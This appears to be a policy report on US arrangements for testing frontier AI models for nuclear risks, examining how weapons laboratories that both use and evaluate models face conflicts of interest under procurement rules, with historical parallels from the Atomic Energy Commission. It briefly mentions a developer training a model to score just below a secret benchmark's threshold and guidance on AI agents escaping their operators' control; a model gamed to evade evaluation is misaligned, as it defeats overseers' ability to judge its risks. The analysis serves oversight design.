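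The order does not guarantee that nuclear experts can test even a covered model. It does not mention the Energy Department, the NNSA or nuclear risks, although it lets the lead agencies coordinate with others "as appropriate". The government's access is also subject to conditions on use. A developer that supplied a model for a hacking test might reasonably object if weapons scientists questioned the model about plutonium, unless its agreement allowed that.

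The NSA also has a double role, because its director now judges models from companies whose products the agency uses. This conflict may bias judgments in the opposite direction from the one at the weapons laboratories, since the order gives the government early access to models with covered status. An agency that wanted early access to a model would have a reason to call it dangerous. The order requires protection for confidential information and intellectual property and against insider threats, but does not address conflicts of interest.

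### What the June memorandum asks of the Energy Department

Three days later the president signed a separate memorandum on the use of AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The text of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) supports this description, since it directs national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available" to their staff "without delay".

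The memorandum also repealed President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, and its associated guidance. The Biden memorandum had directed the Energy Department to seek the ability to test models for nuclear risks. The new memorandum assigns the department several tasks, but seeking that ability is not one of them.

| Task in the June memorandum | The Energy Department's part | Due in 2026 |
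|---|---|---|
| Plan secure computing for national security agencies, including an AI test range | Works with the White House officials who write the plan | 3 September |
| Help AI companies protect their technology, including through joint red-team exercises | Shares the task with the Pentagon, the NSA and the director of national intelligence | 3 October |
| Set up exchanges of AI data and models between agencies | Shares the task with the same three | 3 October |
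| Write a joint strategy for managing AI risks | Works with the agencies that write it | 3 October |
| Develop standard methods for testing AI in national security | None stated | 3 October |
| Develop uses of AI for national security through the Genesis Mission | Leads | No date |

The memorandum thus treats the department mainly as a user of AI and a partner of the companies that make it. The red-team exercises most resemble the NNSA's work on Claude, but they are part of an effort to protect the companies' technology from theft and copying. Testing that protection would mean checking whether a spy could steal the model, rather than what a spy could learn from it, which is what a nuclear evaluator tests. The memorandum assigns the standard testing methods to the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence, and these methods seem to concern systems that the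 government itself plans to use.

Testing AI models for nuclear risks is therefore separate from the formal regime, and the public text no longer contains a presidential instruction to do it. The NNSA can presumably continue this testing as part of its nonproliferation work, because the memorandum leaves agencies' legal authority intact. The president also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which could include a nuclear testing task, and the planned test range might host such tests. But an agency short of money or staff usually protects the work the president has ordered, and the public orders are about adopting AI.

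### An exception for testing

The memorandum improves on the president's February order against Anthropic in one respect, by providing for testing when the government breaks with a supplier. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable a system the government depends on, or change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, and the memorandum's examples include "test and evaluation arrangements".

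On a natural reading, the secretary of energy could drop a company's model from the laboratories and let the NNSA continue testing it. But "test and evaluation" could also have a narrower meaning. In government purchasing, it usually means checking whether a product works well enough to buy, and an agency has little reason to do that with a supplier it has just dropped. The rule covers only contracts, so it may not affect voluntary testing of the kind Anthropic describes.

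An agency head must report each exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. That seems a sensible check on agencies that want to keep a favoured supplier, but for a safety test, the secretary would have to defend working with a company that the president may have attacked in public. A permanent exemption for tests of dangerous abilities would avoid this and would not expire after a year.

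### A framework that nobody outside can read

The administration finished the framework for voluntary reviews by the beginning of August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published it or indicated when it might. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive".

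Altman's remark shows a weakness of leaving disclosure to the companies. A developer can mention a review that went well and keep quiet about one that went badly or never happened. Altman also did not say what the reviewers had tested or found, but many readers would probably assume the model had passed. Developers could use nuclear tests the same way, since a developer benefits from mentioning the NNSA even if the agency's verdict stays secret.

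The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper of the center told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law, and he saw the secrecy as part of a wider lack of openness. He objects more to secrecy about the rules of the process than to secrecy about the answers to the tests. Publishing the rules would let outsiders see, for example, whether a developer may choose which version of a model the government receives.

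The order does not explain why the benchmark must be classified, and the White House did not respond to CBS News' repeated requests for comment. Some reasons for keeping the benchmark itself secret are fairly obvious. Its questions could help an attacker, and a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. Companies also want to protect unreleased products, and the order provides for nondisclosure.

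A columnist made a broader case for secrecy in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, which reported that the White House did not plan to release the details. He acknowledged that nobody approves medicines or checks car safety by secret methods, and that the secrecy did not inspire confidence. But he thought the framework's real purpose was to give the government a head start on what was coming, which could have strategic value in cyber attack and defence that a government would want to keep private. He also doubted that anyone yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so he thought there was not much to hide.

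If he is right, the reviews are more like intelligence gathering than product safety testing. The secrecy would make more sense, but a company's participation should reassure the public much less. His argument would apply poorly to testing models for nuclear risks, because the NNSA does not need a commercial model to learn how to build a bomb and so gains less of a head start from testing one. The main value of such a test is to show whether the public needs protection from the model.

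Nuclear questions and answers still have to stay secret, but most of the rules of the testing process do not. The government could publish which models the NNSA had tested, how long it had spent on each, and whether the testers' own laboratory used the same developer's products.

### Changes since October

CAISI has become harder to rely on as a neutral organizer. After the president told agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two unnamed former officials who said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this.

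In April, the government hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center has stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer contact with the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a better-funded center could test models more thoroughly but have less freedom to publish an unwelcome result.

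These troubles make CAISI less useful as a buffer between the weapons laboratories and the developers. The Energy Department has also moved closer to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. In August, NIST signed a memorandum of understanding with the department's Office of Science to advance AI work under the Genesis Mission, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. That office is separate from the NNSA, and one memorandum is unlikely to influence a test. But the agreement gives NIST a small stake in a programme whose industrial partners include most of the companies that CAISI tests.

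The president announced a new coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. It has 120 days to report on the risks of AI, among other subjects. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the director of national intelligence as its chair and the defense secretary as a member, but does not mention the energy secretary. The body is reportedly studying risks including biosecurity and threats to energy infrastructure and the water supply. Its report will also cover standards for advanced models, so it could still recommend testing them for nuclear risks.

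### Proposals for outside examiners

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that atomic scientists founded in 1945, has proposed that a different body do part of the work. Mingyan Liu argued in its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the June order gives the NSA's director too much authority, because the same person sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the agency has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. The objection applies equally to the NNSA's work on Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

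Liu wants the Pentagon to bring in federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors. These centers do long-term research for a government sponsor under special agreements. She names four candidates, including the MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by the non-profit MITRE. The centers already have secure facilities and suitable staff, so she considers the extra cost manageable. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

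She argues that the centers are independent because their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on funding from the developers they would assess. She concludes that they have no stake in whether a particular model becomes a covered model.

The weapons laboratories show that this conclusion is too strong. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are also federally funded research and development centers. Their budgets come mainly from the government, so they could pass a test based on funding and still strongly want access to the next model. A rule against taking the developer's money would not exclude customers, because they pay the developer. The rule might cover the free credits that companies have pledged to the Genesis Mission, depending on whether it counted gifts in kind.

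Liu's four candidates may well use frontier models in their own research, as most technical organizations now do. They would still have an advantage over the weapons laboratories if they relied on the models less, or if their sponsor had no public partnership with the developers. The Pentagon may not meet the second condition, since it has large contracts with several developers. Liu's proposal is for cyber tests. An outside center for nuclear tests would need people who know weapon design and are allowed to see restricted data, and it would probably have to borrow or hire them from the weapons laboratories.

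### Putting the examiner in the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would place the testing of advanced models in the Energy Department. The department is the obvious place to test for nuclear risks because it has the restricted data, the classified computers and the scientists. A law would also be harder to undo than President Biden's 2024 instruction, which his successor cancelled in a single sentence. If the White House fell out with a developer and told agencies to stop using its models, an office with a legal duty to test would have stronger grounds to keep testing them.

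The secretary of energy also leads the Genesis Mission and has announced partnerships with the companies whose models would be tested. If the department housed the tests, the secretary would oversee both the testing of these companies' models and the department's use of them as a customer. A rule against personal ties, such as scientists owning shares in a developer, would not help, because the whole department has a conflict of interest. Congress could reduce the conflict by giving the testing office its own budget and letting it report directly to congressional committees with the necessary clearances.

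A mandatory programme would make testers much less dependent on developers' goodwill, because the law would oblige developers to supply their models. But the laboratory would still want to use the model, and a department that could delay a release would have more influence over companies whose products and credits it wants. The companies might then offer more generous terms in the hope of a milder verdict, even if nobody proposed such a bargain.

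### Private auditors

The administration's most recent approach relies on the companies themselves. On 29 September, six of them signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but not nuclear threats, as examples of what the controls should cover. Voluntary federal guidance of 16 October on AI agents that escape their operators' control also recommends independent external auditors, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

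A private auditor has no weapons programme or national target for adopting AI, but it depends on the developer more directly than a weapons laboratory does. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted outside evaluation firms, but the Associated Press pointed out that the companies can limit those firms' access and do without their evaluations. An auditor can also be the developer's customer. Financial auditors may generally buy a client's ordinary products without losing their independence. That rule is reasonable for products such as office chairs, but less reasonable for a model that the auditor's staff use for much of their daily work. An AI auditor that adopted the financial rule unchanged would allow such use.

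Private auditors would struggle to judge nuclear answers, since few have staff with the right clearances. But they could check, without seeing classified information, whether a developer sent the NNSA every major model, supplied a version without safeguards, and gave the agency enough time before release. If the NNSA agreed to share its guidance with them, they could also check whether the developer acted on it. These checks would not show whether the NNSA had graded a model too leniently, but they would expose a developer that avoided the test or controlled its timing.

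### A rule that would exclude customers

A definition of independence would have to cover use as well as payment to exclude examiners that are also customers. It could bar an organization from examining a developer's models if the organization or its parent agency relies on them for its own work. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude the weapons laboratories, the NSA and probably most of the research centers that Liu has in mind, and it might leave no examiner who could lawfully judge a bomb design.

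A less strict rule could require only that the people who grade the model's answers, and the managers who set their budgets, neither depend on the model nor report to anyone promoting its use. The NNSA could meet the first condition fairly easily by giving its graders separate tools and managers. The second is harder to meet, because both the agency's administrator and the secretary of energy are promoting the Genesis Mission. The graders would have to report to someone else, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee.

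## What federal conflict-of-interest rules require of the laboratories

The weapons laboratories already have a legal duty to be independent. Contractors run them under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US government purchasing. Its conflict-of-interest rules are meant to keep a contractor's outside interests from distorting its work for the government. These rules don't fit the laboratories' double role as testers and users of AI models well, because the government itself wants both an honest test of a model and the use of it.

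### The text in force

The government is rewriting the regulation part by part. The FAR Council, which maintains it, first issued model wording that agencies could adopt at once as "deviations" from the old text, and is now turning that wording into formal rules. According to *You Said, We Did*, a summary of how public comments shaped the rewrite, the council has published proposed rules for the three parts that matter most here: Part 3 on personal conflicts of interest, Part 9 on organizational ones, and Part 35 on research contracts and research centers.

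The Department of Energy aligned its rules with the new Part 9 on 20 May 2026, in *PF 2026-47 Class Deviation to DEAR Part 909* (2026). The duty of federally funded research and development centers to be independent has moved from section 35.017 to 35.402. A comparison of the old and new text in the law firm Schwabe's *FAR Part 35* (2025) indicates that the wording is shorter but the duty is the same.

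Under Part 35 of the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, such a center must operate "in the public interest with objectivity and independence", be free of organizational conflicts of interest, and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsoring agency. The three weapons laboratories are such centers, sponsored by the Energy Department through the NNSA.

### Three kinds of organizational conflict

Procurement lawyers usually divide organizational conflicts of interest into three types: unequal access to information, biased ground rules and impaired objectivity. The Department of Defense traced these types to a 1995 decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional agency that hears complaints about contract awards. According to Schwabe's *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*, a December 2022 law required the FAR Council to update the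 definitions of all three. Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse* attributes the law to public outcry over a consultancy that was advising drug companies and their federal regulator at the same time.

The council missed its deadline and proposed new rules in January 2025. They would have moved organizational conflicts to a new subpart 3.12 (Federal Register, 2025). But the rewrite of Part 3 that September left the proposal to a separate process, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45*. The existing rules therefore remain in Part 9 of the *FAR Overhaul*, which does not name the three kinds of conflict but has provisions relevant to each.

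Unequal access to information arises when a contractor learns something in one job that gives it an unfair advantage in winning another. When contractors see other companies' proprietary information while advising the government, Part 9 requires them to protect it and use it only for its original purpose. A laboratory with unreleased models from both OpenAI and Anthropic would have to keep each company's secrets from the other. Developers could also gain an advantage, as Anthropic may have when it learned some of the warning signs the NNSA looks for while building its nuclear classifier. That knowledge could help the company if the agency later invited bids for a monitored chatbot.

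Biased ground rules arise when a company helps write the requirements for a purchase and then competes to supply it. If the NNSA required every model at its laboratories to have a nuclear classifier and copied Anthropic's design into the requirement, rival developers could reasonably complain. Part 9 generally bars a company that writes the complete specification for an existing product from supplying that product for a reasonable time. It exempts companies that did the development work, on the grounds that their head start is unavoidable and therefore not unfair. Anthropic might qualify for that exemption.

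Impaired objectivity is the type of conflict most relevant to testing. In the 1995 decision, the GAO was concerned that a firm's relationship with a company could undermine its impartial advice about that company's work. Part 9's specific rule on evaluation is narrow. It bars a contractor from evaluating its own offers to the government, or a competitor's, without safeguards to ensure objectivity. A laboratory that uses Claude is not offering to sell it, so use alone would not bring the laboratory's evaluation of Claude under this rule.

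The broader principle in Part 9 is to prevent "conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment", and officials must use common sense in situations the specific rules do not cover. Testing a model while depending on it seems to fit the description of conflicting roles well.

### What the operating contracts add

Most of the duties in Part 9 arise before the government awards a contract. The contracting officer, the official who awards and manages the contract, must identify potential conflicts early and "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" the significant ones. But a laboratory's operating contract lasts for years, and the NNSA can assign a test of a new model under it, so there may be no new award to prompt another check.

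The operating contract partly fills this gap. The Energy Department has long required these contracts to include a conflict-of-interest clause. The standard clause is meant to keep contractors from being biased by financial, contractual, organizational or other interests related to their work. If the relevant facts change after the award, the contractor must tell the contracting officer in writing and can propose ways to deal with any resulting conflict. A new site-wide licence for a model that the laboratory also tests could be such a change.

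The exact wording may differ between laboratories. In proposing to revise its acquisition rules, the Department of Energy (2023) sought to standardize its clauses and eliminate the need for various local versions. The contracts also have to account for the companies that own the laboratories' operators. If an operator's parent company owned a large stake in an AI developer, the clause would clearly apply, because the parent could profit from a lenient evaluation.

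Money from the sponsor is harder to classify. The operators' fees depend partly on the NNSA's assessment of their performance. If the agency rewarded a laboratory for adopting AI quickly, the agency would be giving the operator a financial reason to protect its access to the models.

### How the rules apply to three cases

No rule in Part 9 or Part 35 deals specifically with a laboratory that tests and uses the same AI model. The table shows how the existing rules would most likely apply to three versions of the problem.

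| Situation | Closest rules | Likely demand | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory tests a model for which it holds a site-wide licence | The research center's duty of independence and the principle against conflicting roles | Disclosure to the department, and safeguards if the conflict is significant | The contracting officer; senior officials if a waiver is necessary |
| A laboratory tests a model whose developer has given it computing or engineers | The same duty, plus the rules on joint research or work for outsiders | Approval of the arrangement, disclosure, and limits on the developer's role | Department officials who approve the arrangement |
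| A scientist who grades the answers also leads a project built on the model | Rules on employees' personal conflicts | Disclosure by the scientist, and a different grader if necessary | Mainly the laboratory |

### A laboratory with a licence

Livermore is the obvious example of a laboratory that may be both a customer and a tester. It has site-wide access to Claude and has probably, though not certainly, helped to test the model. Part 9 does not bar customers from evaluating their suppliers' products. This is usually sensible, because a laboratory that tests a laser before buying more has good reason to look for defects.

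A laboratory that uses an AI model normally has a reason, as a customer, to find the model's problems. In a nuclear risk evaluation, however, the dangerous ability being tested for may be one that the laboratory wants to use, in which case its interest as a customer no longer gives it that reason.

The contracting officer would have to decide whether the conflict was significant. A few licences for office work probably wouldn't create a significant conflict, but the case for safeguards would be stronger if hundreds of weapons scientists relied on the model and had no good substitute. Reasonable safeguards would include choosing graders who don't use the model in their own projects and having another team regrade some of both the low and high scores.

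Excluding the laboratory would be drastic, since there may be nobody else with the expertise to run the test. If the officer thought safeguards could not solve the problem, the department could waive the rule. Under Part 9, a waiver request must be in writing and describe the extent of the conflict. The agency head cannot delegate the decision below the head of a contracting activity, the senior official responsible for a purchasing organization.

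The disclosure duty in Part 35 does little in this case, because the laboratory must disclose its affairs to the Energy Department, which presumably already knows about a site-wide licence. The duty would not have required anyone to tell the public about Livermore's access, which the public learned about from Anthropic's announcement.

### A developer that contributes computing or engineers

The rules on a developer's contributions to a laboratory depend on how the developer makes them. A federal law on joint research lets laboratories accept staff, services and equipment from companies under cooperative research and development agreements. A laboratory can provide its own staff and equipment in return, but cannot give the company federal money. For laboratories run by contractors, the department must approve the agreement, so it can ask whether the laboratory is also testing the company's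 models.

A developer might instead pay the laboratory to do the test. Part 35 calls an outside organization that funds specific work a "nonsponsor". The department must have clear rules on whether a center may accept such work, including the procedures and any limits on who may pay. These rules could let the developer pay for a test while the government controls its design and reporting, but the laboratory would still have a reason to please a paying client.

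A good test requires some help from the developer, such as access to the model and technical advice. This help is a problem mainly if the developer's engineers influence the grading. Computing credits or engineers for the laboratory's own research are different, because the laboratory benefits from them whether or not it is testing anything. Many companies have pledged such help to the Genesis Mission.

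In the closest example in Part 9, an agency that regulates an industry hires a contractor to help process licence applications. The contractor should not consult for any applicant during the contract or for a reasonable period afterwards. If a laboratory that judged OpenAI's models also did research for OpenAI, the same reasoning would suggest keeping the two jobs apart.

A waiting period would be hard to apply to AI, though. Restrictions of this type must end on a specific date or at an identifiable event. Developers release models so often that a laboratory might begin testing the next one before the waiting period for the last one ended. The department could instead prohibit research contributions from any developer whose models the laboratory regularly tests. That would protect the tests better, but the laboratory might lose useful equipment and help.

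### A grader with a project at stake

A Los Alamos physicist might grade a model's answers about weapon design while also leading a project built on the same model. Her project would suffer if her grades delayed the next version. Outsiders would probably see this as a conflict more readily than they would a department-wide partnership, but the rules on personal conflicts may not clearly cover it.

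Federal conflict-of-interest rules deal better with financial conflicts than with other kinds. A criminal law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, such as a decision about a company whose shares they own. Under the new Part 3 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, as Schwabe quotes it, government employees also may not accept gifts or anything else of monetary value from companies that seek business with their agency. Most scientists at the weapons laboratories work for contractors, so these rules generally do not apply to them directly.

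Part 3 does have a conflict-of-interest rule for contractor employees, but it covers only those who perform "acquisition functions closely associated with" inherently governmental work, such as helping an agency choose a supplier. These employees must disclose their interests, and an employer that cannot satisfactorily prevent or reduce an employee's personal conflict must not assign that employee the task. Grading a model's answer about plutonium is not an acquisition function in any ordinary sense, though the rule might apply if the NNSA used the grade to decide whether to buy the model.

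Older Energy Department rules for operating contractors applied more directly to the physicist's situation. They barred an employee from evaluating another organization's technical work for the department if the employee worked for that organization or had a significant financial interest in it. Under those rules, a paid consultant to OpenAI should not have evaluated OpenAI's models. The department has been revising its acquisition rules, so current contracts may word this restriction differently.

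Leading a project built on the model is not a job with the developer or an investment in it. The older rules also had a general ban on employees influencing decisions when their personal concerns might be incompatible with the government's interest. An ambitious scientist's attachment to her project could count as such a concern. But if the NNSA had funded the project and wanted it to succeed, she could argue that her interest and the government's were the same.

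This case has the easiest remedy of the three. The laboratory can ask every grader about current projects, shares and outside work, then choose someone else where necessary. It would lose one grader and could keep both the test and the licence. But the laboratory usually makes the decision, so the physicist's fairness would be judged by her own managers, who may also want her project to succeed.

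### When the government has the conflicting interest

The conflict rules work best when a contractor wants something that the government does not. For example, a consultancy may want fees from drug companies while the government wants honest advice about their drugs. When the laboratories both test and use AI models, the NNSA wants an accurate test and the laboratories want access to the best models, and both are legitimate government aims. One could therefore argue that the laboratories have no outside interest.

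Several provisions support that argument. Under Part 9, the agency head can waive a conflict rule if applying it "would not be in the Government's interest". The secretary of energy could reasonably grant a waiver on the grounds that the laboratories need the most capable models and that only their scientists can test them. But the secretary also leads the Genesis Mission, and so would share the laboratories' conflict.

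Part 35 has a similar limitation. A sponsoring agreement can last no more than five years, and the sponsor must review the center before renewing it. The review must consider the center's objectivity and independence as part of how well it meets "the sponsor's needs". The head of the sponsoring agency then decides whether to continue the sponsorship. If the Energy Department needs its laboratories to adopt AI quickly, a laboratory could do well in the review by doing so, even though this makes its tests of AI less independent.

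According to Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025), a 2011 proposal would have let agencies accept a risk of impaired objectivity without a formal waiver. The council withdrew that proposal in 2021, though Inside Government Contracts considers it a forerunner of the 2025 one. Letting an agency accept the risk makes sense when a bad report on its office software would harm only the agency, but a lenient test of an AI model's nuclear risks could harm people outside the government who have not agreed to the risk.

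There are also good arguments that the existing rules cover this conflict. Part 35 requires research centers to operate in the public interest, which is a broader duty than serving the sponsor. Part 9 covers nonprofit organizations created largely or wholly with government funds, so reliance on public money does not exempt a contractor. Its principle against conflicting roles can apply even when neither role is for a private client. A contracting officer who wanted to separate testers from users could rely on these provisions.

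A 1999 GAO decision, *DZS/Baker*, gives some support for applying the same reasoning to the government itself. The Air Force was comparing companies' proposals with the cost of keeping certain work in-house, and most of its evaluators held jobs that might have been contracted out. The GAO accepted that the organizational conflict rules did not directly apply to government agencies, but used them as a guide to the government's general duty of impartiality. It upheld the companies' complaints.

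The decision suggests that a conflict of interest can be harmful even when the interest belongs to the government. But the Air Force evaluators could have lost their jobs, a more direct stake than losing access to a chatbot. The case also arose from a competition in which companies had been treated unfairly and could complain. A nuclear risk evaluation normally has no losing bidder. A member of the public who suspected that the NNSA had been too lenient could not file a bid protest, and a rival developer could file one only if the test affected a contract award.

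The broader reading of the rules therefore seems legally plausible but hard to enforce, because the main enforcers are officials of the department that wants the models. The department's inspector general could also investigate, and congressional committees could ask questions.

### Using the existing rules better

The Energy Department could reduce the conflict by letting another agency commission the tests. Under Part 35, a federal agency can contract directly with a research center if the center's sponsor, here the Energy Department, permits it. The center can do work for other agencies if the private sector cannot provide it, and classified nuclear testing of AI models easily meets that condition. The Commerce Department's testing center, for example, could pay a team at Los Alamos and receive its results directly. The scientists would still work for a laboratory that wanted the model,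 but their client would have less reason to prefer a favorable result. The Energy Department could presumably end the arrangement later.

When a sponsor sets up a center, Part 35 also requires it to have enough expertise to evaluate the center's work "adequately and objectively," and later reviews must confirm that it still does. For tests of AI models on nuclear topics, the NNSA would need some federal experts who could read the model's answers and challenge the laboratory's grades. If it relied on the laboratory to confirm its own grades, it would have only a weak check on a biased test.

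The companies' announcements about Los Alamos and Livermore do not appear to include a plan for managing the conflict between testing and use, and the executive order that launched the Genesis Mission contains no such plan. The NNSA may still have an unpublished one. Part 9 requires a written analysis when a contracting officer finds a significant potential conflict in a planned purchase, but it does not require publication. Any waiver request and decision go into the contract file.

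A published plan could state who chooses the graders, whether they may use the model in their own projects, and whether the developer has given the laboratory anything beyond what the test requires. If the department waived a rule, publishing the waiver request would be especially useful, because the request must describe how serious the conflict is.

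## Earlier conflicts in US nuclear institutions: the Atomic Energy Commission and the yearly warhead assessment

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the Energy Department's predecessor, had a similar conflict of interest. It ran the weapons laboratories from 1947, and it both promoted civil nuclear power and licensed the reactors. Congress responded by breaking up the agency. The laboratories that design US warheads also report every year on whether the warheads still work. Congress addressed that conflict by having other experts, most of them from inside the nuclear weapons system, check the reports.

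### The agency that promoted and licensed reactors

A 1954 law made the AEC responsible both for helping to create a nuclear power industry, partly by paying for research and early reactors, and for deciding whether each reactor was safe enough to run. In 1961 the AEC put its regulators under a separate director who reported directly to the commissioners. This separation resembles the NNSA's current division between the officials who commission AI tests and those who maintain the warheads. But the same AEC commissioners oversaw both regulation and development, and the development side kept control of reactor safety research, so the regulators depended on experiments that the development side chose and paid for.

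The weakness of this arrangement became public in a dispute about emergency core cooling. Reactor fuel stays dangerously hot after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system must return water to the fuel within minutes, or the fuel may melt. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested such a system on a small mock-up, and steam pressure kept most of the emergency water from reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the calculations the AEC used to license reactors, but the mock-up differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the results did not prove that real systems would fail.

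The AEC issued interim safety criteria in June 1971 without a hearing. Opponents of nuclear plants then challenged the criteria in one licensing case after another, so the AEC called a single national hearing. It ran from January 1972 to July 1973, with 125 days of sessions and more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The main challenger was the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT in 1969, whose representatives cross-examined the AEC's experts.

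The hearings revealed that some of those experts had doubted the criteria all along. Before the AEC adopted the criteria, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar of the regulatory staff had warned in a memo that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to provide a clear basis for licensing. Researchers at Oak Ridge, a national laboratory that did safety work for the AEC, also testified that they had doubts. One of them, Philip Rittenhouse, named more than two dozen other specialists who he said had reservations.

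Dissent seems to have hurt careers. Rosen lost charge of his branch around the time of the hearings, and Oak Ridge lost funding for safety research. Alvin Weinberg, the laboratory's director, had pressed for more attention to safety and was forced out in 1973. He later recalled a powerful congressman telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. It is hard to say how much of this was punishment, because Weinberg also disagreed with the AEC about which type of reactor to develop, and agencies reorganize for ordinary reasons. But scientists at other laboratories could see what had happened to him.

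The dissenters changed the result somewhat. In its final rule, announced in December 1973, the AEC lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and tightened other requirements. The Union of Concerned Scientists still thought the rule too weak. Larger experiments in Idaho, starting in the late 1970s, showed that fuel stayed considerably cooler than the required calculations predicted, and in 1988 regulators allowed companies to use more realistic calculations.

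The AEC's engineering judgment was therefore probably better than its critics believed. But in 1972 the agency was unlikely to convince them, because it had promoted the reactors, controlled the research and kept its staff's doubts private. An agency with this kind of conflict can lose public trust even when it is roughly right. The NNSA would find it harder to regain trust after a disputed AI test, because nobody could cross-examine its experts in public about bomb design.

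### What the split of 1974 changed

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. It assigned development to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, and licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC has five commissioners, no more than three of whom may belong to the same party. Congress also gave the NRC its own research office so that regulators could commission the experiments they wanted.

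The weapons laboratories stayed with the agency that developed nuclear technology. The act told officials to study whether the military work should move to the Pentagon or another agency, but it was not moved. Congress had split the AEC because it both promoted and regulated civil nuclear power, whereas no agency licensed warheads. As a result, the government's knowledge of weapon design stayed with an organization whose purpose is to develop and maintain technology, and the NRC has no comparable staff of weapon designers.

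Regulation improved under the NRC, which had no duty to make nuclear power succeed and whose staff gained a formal procedure for recording professional disagreements. In 1978 Congress also protected nuclear workers from retaliation for reporting safety problems. This protection is stronger than a manager's promise because a worker can take an employer to the Labor Department.

But the NRC inherited many of the AEC's regulators and their habits. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that the NRC retained some of the old promotional attitude and had sometimes favoured the industry's convenience over safety. Critics made a similar complaint about the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The NRC let the plant run for several weeks after the date by which NRC staff had wanted it inspected, and in 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a large hole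 in the reactor's steel lid. The agency's inspector general found that a wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced the NRC's decision to allow the delay.

Supporters of nuclear power make the opposite complaint, that an agency blamed for accidents but given no credit for electricity will be too cautious. President Trump made much the same argument in an executive order of May 2025, which told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The following month he dismissed one of its commissioners. Separating the regulator from the agency that promoted nuclear power did not prevent a president who wanted more reactors from influencing it.

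The split also did not give the regulator a completely separate set of experts. The NRC has long paid Energy Department laboratories, including Sandia, to do safety research. The split changed who commissioned the research and received the results. Another agency could commission nuclear tests of AI models from a weapons laboratory in the same way. It would depend on that laboratory more than the NRC depends on Sandia, because the NRC can also turn to reactor engineers at universities and private companies.

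### How the laboratories assess their own warheads

Congress has always left the assessment of warheads to the laboratories that design them. While the United States still exploded weapons underground, a test could immediately show that a designer was wrong. After explosive testing stopped in 1992, the government needed another way to find out whether old warheads worked. President Clinton ordered a yearly assessment in 1995, and Congress made it a legal requirement in 2002.

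GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) describes the procedure in the 2005 and 2006 cycles, each of which took about 14 months and produced seven types of report. Some details may have changed since. The dates below come from current law.

| Step | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report on each type of warhead | Los Alamos or Livermore for the nuclear part, with Sandia | None in the law |
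| Challenge to the technical findings | A "red team" with experts from all three laboratories | Before the director reports |
| Assessment letter | Each laboratory director | 1 December |
| Separate assessment | The commander of US Strategic Command, who would use the weapons | 1 December |
| Delivery of the letters to the president, unchanged | The secretaries of energy and defense | 1 February |
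| Delivery to Congress, with any comments | The president | 15 March |
| Direct briefing of Congress if the president does not deliver | The laboratory directors and the commander | 30 March |

To prepare the technical reports, technicians first take apart, inspect and test randomly chosen weapons. If they find a possible defect, the laboratory investigates its cause and how far it extends. Scientists also simulate the explosion on computers and check the simulations against records of past nuclear tests.

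For the nuclear part of the warhead, Los Alamos and Livermore compare margins with uncertainties. The margin is the gap between the expected performance of a critical feature and the level at which it would fail. If a component had to deliver at least 100 units of energy and scientists expected it to deliver 130, the margin would be 30. That would be comfortable if the uncertainty were 10 units, but not if it were 40. Ageing can cause concern by reducing the margin or increasing the uncertainty.

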